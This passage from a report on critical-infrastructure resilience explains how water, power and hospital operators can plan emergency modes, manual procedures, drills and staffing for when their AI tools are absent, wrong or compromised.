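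The same utility is poorly placed to adjust the tool and investigate its mistakes. Watters wants direct funding, shared detection tools and regional coordination so that each small utility doesn't have to build its own security programme. Security companies stand to gain from this spending, but his description of the problem is hard to dispute. Joint purchasing, which suits pump tools, would also suit a shared night-time security service.

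The White House's June order and Gold Eagle programme may fill part of the gap, but wider access to tools doesn't show that they contain attacks. A utility or hospital offered an AI defence service should ask how many attacks the service has contained at organisations of a similar size, how many machines it has isolated by mistake and who answers calls overnight.

A small utility can reduce its risk this month by taking its controllers off the internet, closing unused vendor connections and listing the devices that must never be isolated automatically. It can then turn on automatic blocking of known malicious messages, and automatic isolation of office laptops after a successful month-long silent trial. The pumps and dosing equipment can stay on passive monitoring for as long as the utility likes, because an intruder is likely to reach the office network first once the controllers are off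 the internet.

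## Emergency procedures and operation without the AI

When a utility isolates a plant during an attack, it also cuts off any AI tool that runs in the cloud. Staff then have to do the tool's work as well as their own during the emergency. A simple mistake can cause the same problem. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports that the transportation secretary told the Senate a wrongly configured router had caused a recent nationwide halt to US air traffic.

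### Adding AI failure to existing plans

CISA and its partners advise operators to add AI failures to their existing incident and safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. This works better than a separate AI plan because an operator facing a flood will open the flood plan. The agencies also want an inventory of the AI and everything that relies on it. Things that rely on the AI are easy to forget. For example, nobody would think of a supervisor's spreadsheet as AI, but it might take its repair priorities from the pump tool.

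The plan should cover a tool that is absent, wrong or compromised, since each needs a different first step.

| The tool is | How staff may find out | First step | Before it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No new reading on the screen for five minutes | Confirm that the fallback has taken over | Check that the tool's data is complete again |
| Wrong | Its output disagrees with an independent reading | Turn it off and review what staff did on its advice | Find the cause and repeat the relevant tests |
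| Compromised | Its account tries a forbidden command | Cancel its credentials and save its logs | Install a known good version and compare every setting with the approved copy |

A failed alerting tool can go unnoticed because it produces no alerts, just like a working tool when nothing is wrong. If a hospital's tool for detecting deteriorating patients stops at midnight, nurses may take the lack of alerts to mean that everyone is stable. The screen should show the time of the last reading, and a separate program should sound an alarm when that reading gets too old.

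If a tool has been compromised, staff also have to doubt its earlier output. An intruder could have been hiding pump warnings for weeks, so a mechanic should inspect the pumps the tool marked as healthy, starting with those with no standby.

### Continue, recommend only or off

In an emergency, each tool should be in one of three modes. In "continue" mode, the tool keeps its ordinary authority. In "recommend only" mode, it returns to the recommendation stage. In "off" mode, the process runs on the fallback and staff ignore the tool's output.

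*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI designed for uncertainty it can represent statistically struggles with cascading failures and crises beyond its training assumptions. This is a good reason to reduce the AI's authority by default. But some tools do well under stress, as the AI at the French wastewater plants did in heavy rain, so the decision for each tool should depend on whether its trial covered the conditions in question.

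The invented town might settle its modes in advance like this:

| Tool | Severe storm | Running on generators | Suspected intruder on the tool's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank scheduling, which acts alone | Continue if its trial covered similar storms, otherwise off | Off | Off |
| Pump-failure warnings | Recommend only | Off | Off |
| Alerts about deteriorating patients | Recommend only | Recommend only, if readings still arrive on time | Off |
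| Crew scheduling | Off | Recommend only | Off |
| Isolation of office laptops | Continue | Continue | Continue, unless the tool itself may be compromised |

The laptop tool is the exception because the town needs it most during an attack. Crew scheduling is switched off in a storm because the planner would have to check hundreds of proposed jobs, and a dispatcher with a written priority list can do better.

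"Recommend only" can be the worst of the three options for a tool that normally acts alone, because an operator has to check each recommendation. The tank tool may start or stop pumps four times an hour at each tank. If the town has four tanks and each check takes three minutes, the operator could spend 48 minutes of every hour on approvals during a storm. The ordinary level controller needs no approvals, so "off" is usually better for this tool.

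Whoever declares the emergency, such as the shift supervisor or the nurse in charge, should also set each AI tool's operating mode. Anyone on shift can still turn a tool off. Even when staff are short, nobody should be able to give a tool more authority than it had before the emergency, because skipping its promotion criteria is especially risky then.

Staff also need to be able to tell which mode applies without asking the AI. On the pump controller, a physical switch could set whether the AI's commands are accepted or ignored, with a lamp wired to the switch to show the setting. On a ward, a card at the nurses' station would be enough. The supervisor announces each change aloud, someone repeats it back, and the outgoing shift states the mode at handover. Anyone unsure of the mode should treat the tool as off.

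AI tools shouldn't restart automatically when an emergency ends. After a flood, for example, the plant may have new sensors and a week of missing data. Each tool's owner should decide when to put it back into use, under the usual rules for changed equipment.

### Decide what service to keep running

Before writing manual procedures, an operator has to decide how much service it must maintain and for whom. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2026) starts with the minimum systems and networks that a critical service needs, followed by the critical customers who depend on it. The town's power utility puts the hospital and the water plant first, and the water plant puts the hospital and the fire hydrants first.

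The operator also has to decide how long it may need to run without the AI. Cybersecurity Dive quotes CISA's advice to prepare for isolated operation "for weeks to months". The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *New guidance to help fortify Australia’s critical infrastructure* encourages operators to be able to run critical services in isolation for three months.

These targets are for isolation, during which local controllers may keep working, so staff would not normally have to turn valves by hand for three months. But they may have to replace some automatic measurements with manual ones, and a long isolation uses up supplies that a short drill does not use. If the water plant's chlorine analyser fails and operators test the water by hand every hour, they need 24 × 90 = 2,160 tests for three months. A plant with one box of 100 tests would run out on the fifth day.

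### The minimum for working by hand

Each hospital ward needs blank order forms, paper medication records and observation charts. It also needs a recent printout for every patient, showing allergies, current medicines and when the patient last received each one. A local computer and printer on emergency power can produce these printouts every few hours without the main record system.

The printout will always be slightly out of date. If the ward prints every four hours and the system fails three hours after the last printout, the printout won't show doses given in those three hours. Nurses should confirm recent doses with the colleague who gave them before giving another.

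During a computer outage, nurses can replace the AI's alerts with the conventional early-warning score, which they can add up on paper. Runners can carry samples and results between the ward and the laboratory, and whoever takes an urgent result by telephone should repeat it back. When the computers are working again, staff have to enter the paper records before restarting the AI. Otherwise, gaps in the data, such as 12 hours without a blood pressure reading, may lead to misleading scores.

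Operators at a water plant need to be able to start each pump from its own panel, read the tank level from a gauge at the tank and find every important valve on a paper map. The map should show which way each valve turns and how many turns close it. The necessary handles and keys should hang beside the map.

Chemical dosing also needs a calculation that someone can do at 3 a.m.:

feed rate (litres an hour) = flow (cubic metres an hour) × target dose (milligrams per litre) ÷ strength of the solution (grams per litre)

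In a hypothetical example, a plant with a flow of 50 cubic metres an hour, a target dose of 1 milligram per litre and a solution of 100 grams per litre needs a feed rate of 0.5 litres an hour. The feed rate doubles if the flow doubles. A printed table of feed rates for common flows is safer than asking a tired operator to do the division.

The operator then has to test the water with a portable kit, because stored chlorine solution weakens over time and the dosing pump may not deliver what its dial shows. The chlorine trip should stay in service throughout, since it doesn't depend on the AI or the controller.

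A power utility's control room needs a printed diagram of the network, a list of switches that crews can operate by hand, and radios that work without the public telephone network. The operator reads out one switching step at a time. The crew repeats the step before carrying it out, then reports when it is done. Someone else marks each change on the diagram. Without this record, an operator could energise a line while another crew is working on it.

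Crews should restore power in sections, following the list of critical customers where the network allows it. After a long outage, heaters and refrigerators all start together, so demand can be higher than before the fault. Reconnecting the whole town at once could trip the line again.

### Phones, logins and contact lists

A manual procedure is useless if it is stored on a server that nobody can reach. CISA advises operators to assume that telecommunications, the internet, vendors and service providers may all be unreliable, and that attackers may have some access to the operational network, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*.

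In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and many organisations discovered dependencies they had not known about. An AI response tool and its fallback could likewise fail together if both run on machines that receive the same update.

The town can list what it needs in an emergency and trace what each item relies on:

| What staff need | What it may rely on | Separate arrangement |
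|---|---|---|
| Telephones | The office network or a cloud telephone service | Radios, with a printed list of channels |
| Contact list | The cloud email directory | A paper list, checked every three months |
| Procedures | A shared drive, or a chatbot that looks them up | Printed copies in the control room and in each truck |
| Logins | A cloud service that approves every sign-in | A local emergency account, with its password in a sealed envelope |
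| Control software | The vendor's licensing server | A licence that works offline, tested in advance |

Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* advises operators to identify recovery procedures that depend on licensing servers or business network connections. An engineer may have a perfect backup of the control software and still be unable to start it if the licensing server is unreachable. WaterISAC recommends keeping a printed copy of the isolation plan and highlights advice that utilities treat any link from a telecommunications carrier as hostile.

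Buying two AI tools from different vendors may not protect against a failure, because both may use the same cloud company or the same model. In *From Code to Concrete*, Bob Kolasky, who works on critical infrastructure at Exiger, calls for stress tests of the systems that AI depends on, so that one failure doesn't spread. He is writing about the wider technology industry, and a town can't run such tests on a cloud provider.

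On a quiet afternoon, a town could disconnect one office from the internet for an hour and ask staff to find the flood procedure, log in to a spare controller, call the on-call chemist and reach the hospital. Each failure shows a dependency that was missing from the system diagrams.

### Do staff lose their skills?

CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They don't estimate the size of this risk.

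A 2025 study of colonoscopy found that doctors' detection without AI was lower after they had started using AI routinely. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the difference. It also concerned a visual skill that doctors use many times a week, whereas a water operator may need to dose chlorine by hand once in five years. With so little practice, the operator could forget more than a doctor would, with or without AI.

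Ransomware attacks and the CrowdStrike failure have also forced hospitals to work without some of their computers. Such outages can cut off access to patient records and laboratory results at the same time, so they are a poor guide to the harm from losing one AI tool. They are more relevant to emergencies in which the AI and the ordinary systems fail together.

The closest evidence on plant operators comes from the French wastewater study. Electricity use rose while the AI was off, but the rise wasn't a clear sign that operators had lost skill. The researchers didn't test whether operators could run a plant by hand.

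The investment firm Team8 (2026) claims that hospitals' manual procedures are "rarely rehearsed, rarely staffed, and often no longer viable at scale". That may be too sweeping, but any hospital can check whether it is true of its own procedures.

Regular practice is the obvious way to keep operators able to work without the AI. Suppose each of the water plant's four crews runs the tanks without it for one 12-hour shift a month. The AI is then off for 4 of about 60 shifts, and the town gives up roughly 7% of the savings, a modest loss for having operators who have done the job themselves within the past month.

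### An unannounced drill

CISA recommends practising the switch to manual operation. Crowell & Moring interprets this as calling for exercises and drills as well as written plans. A team can begin by talking through a hypothetical failure, then turn the AI off for an hour after telling everyone. After that, the team is ready for an unannounced drill.

The example below is for the water plant, and all its numbers are invented. The drill leader turns off the tank tool and switches the level controller to manual, because an attack could disable both.

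| Part of the drill | Setting |
|---|---|
| Who knows | The plant manager, the drill leader and a standby operator; everyone else knows only that such drills take place |
| Start | A night shift, with the tank 70% full and outflow of no more than 100 cubic metres an hour |
| Duration | 12 hours, including a shift change |
| Tasks | Notice the failure, announce the mode, run the pumps from their panels, test the water every hour, calculate the chlorine dose and reach the hospital from the paper contact list |
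| Measures | Minutes until someone notices, minutes until the pumps are under manual control, errors, and the number of people needed |
| Pass mark | Noticed within 10 minutes and under control within 30; no wrong valve or unsafe dose calculation; no missed water test; no more staff than the shift and its on-call operator |
| Stop | Any real emergency, a tank level below 60%, or a request from any operator |

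The time limit should be based on how much time the process allows, because a limit based on last year's result would only compare staff with their past performance, which may have been too slow. At 70%, the tank holds 200 cubic metres above the level where the interlock starts the pumps. With an outflow of 100 cubic metres an hour, the tank takes two hours to fall to that level, so a 30-minute limit leaves 90 minutes in reserve.

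A short drill would show only that staff can take over. A 12-hour drill also tests whether they can keep going when they get tired and have to hand over an unfamiliar way of working to the next shift. During the drill, the ordinary controller should keep dosing the chlorine while operators calculate the dose on paper and compare it with the controller's, because practising on the town's drinking water would be an unnecessary risk.

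At a power utility, the crew can practise the voice procedure on a spare switch or a line that serves no customers. The control-room staff can work from the printed diagram while a second operator watches the normal screens.

Hospitals have to be more careful about turning off an alerting tool. The drill leader can hide the alerts from the nurses on one ward while another nurse monitors the alerts in a separate room. If the ward staff haven't responded to a sick patient within a few minutes, that nurse calls them and records a miss. The hospital can practise using paper medication records with fictitious patients, because keeping two sets of records for real patients risks giving someone a double dose.

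If a crew fails a drill, the tool should return to the previous stage on that crew's shifts until the crew passes a repeat drill, held within, for example, 30 days. The team should first look for causes such as a missing key or an out-of-date map, which are cheaper to fix than a lack of skill. If the drill needed more people than the roster provides, more training won't solve the problem.

Even if all four crews pass once, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 53%. The town can learn more from the crews' times and errors than from the number of passes, particularly if takeover gets slower each year.

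### Small operators and the Fragile Foundations project

A town with two water operators can't run a 12-hour drill like this one without hiring cover. *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project that is trying to find advice that suits such places. The project brings together volunteers to help small and rural operators that it calls "cyber-poor" and whose failure would put lives at risk. It began on 3 September 2026 and ends on 10 December, with findings to follow.

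One of its five working groups is writing jargon-free guidance for these operators and questions they can ask suppliers and insurers. The group suggests that the best advice may be to hold a "Day Without Internet", a drill in which staff work manually with the connection off. It also thinks solutions are more likely to come from better engineering, or from removing complexity and connections, than from more cybersecurity products.

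*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, from the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, agrees that keeping services running is important, but it also wants the government to support AI-enabled cyber defences for industrial equipment. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks operators with few cybersecurity resources are unlikely to deploy such defences. The institute's approach is more realistic for the smallest utilities, because a paper map and a valve key cost very little and need no software updates. However, running for a day without the internet is still only a proposal, and a small utility should start by trying it for an hour.

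### When the AI has replaced the people

A utility may have cut the jobs that its manual procedures depend on. Suppose a plant used to have two operators on every shift, which took eight people working 42 hours a week. After introducing AI, the plant moves to one operator per shift and keeps four people. An attack then forces it back to manual operation, which needs two per shift. The four operators would each have to work 84 hours a week. They might manage that for a few days, but not for the three months in Australia's target.

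In *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky make a broader version of this argument. They expect AI to gradually displace human labour in critical infrastructure, which would increase reliance on AI and leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and say utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

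They also point out that AI in turn depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. If a storm knocks out the telecommunications lines and a power utility needs a cloud tool to plan its repairs, it can't use the tool until it has restored the service the tool depends on. A power utility should therefore always be able to restore power without the AI.

Pendleton and colleagues want remedies in place now, before changing course becomes too difficult and expensive. They think current investment in AI is strong enough to bear the cost. Their recommendations to federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies draw on established practice for making new technology safer.

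The paper's claim that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid doesn't describe most small utilities, many of which have barely started using it. But this supports the paper's point about timing, because a town that still has its old controller and experienced operators can keep both for much less than it would cost to replace them.

Keeping four extra operators for an emergency that may never come could cost more than the AI saves. A plant can often avoid this expense by keeping its conventional automation in good order. If the old controllers can run the plant with one operator, the plant needs extra people only when it loses both the AI and the controllers. It can prepare for that more cheaply than by employing them full-time, for example by training mechanics to operate the pumps, paying retired operators to attend two drills a year, or agreeing in advance which services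 to reduce.

Neighbouring utilities can also lend staff, although a regional storm or a fault at a shared vendor may leave them with the same problem.

The plan for any AI tool should state how many people manual operation needs, where they would come from and how quickly they could arrive. The utility shouldn't count saved wages as a benefit, or cut any posts, until a drill with the smaller roster has succeeded.
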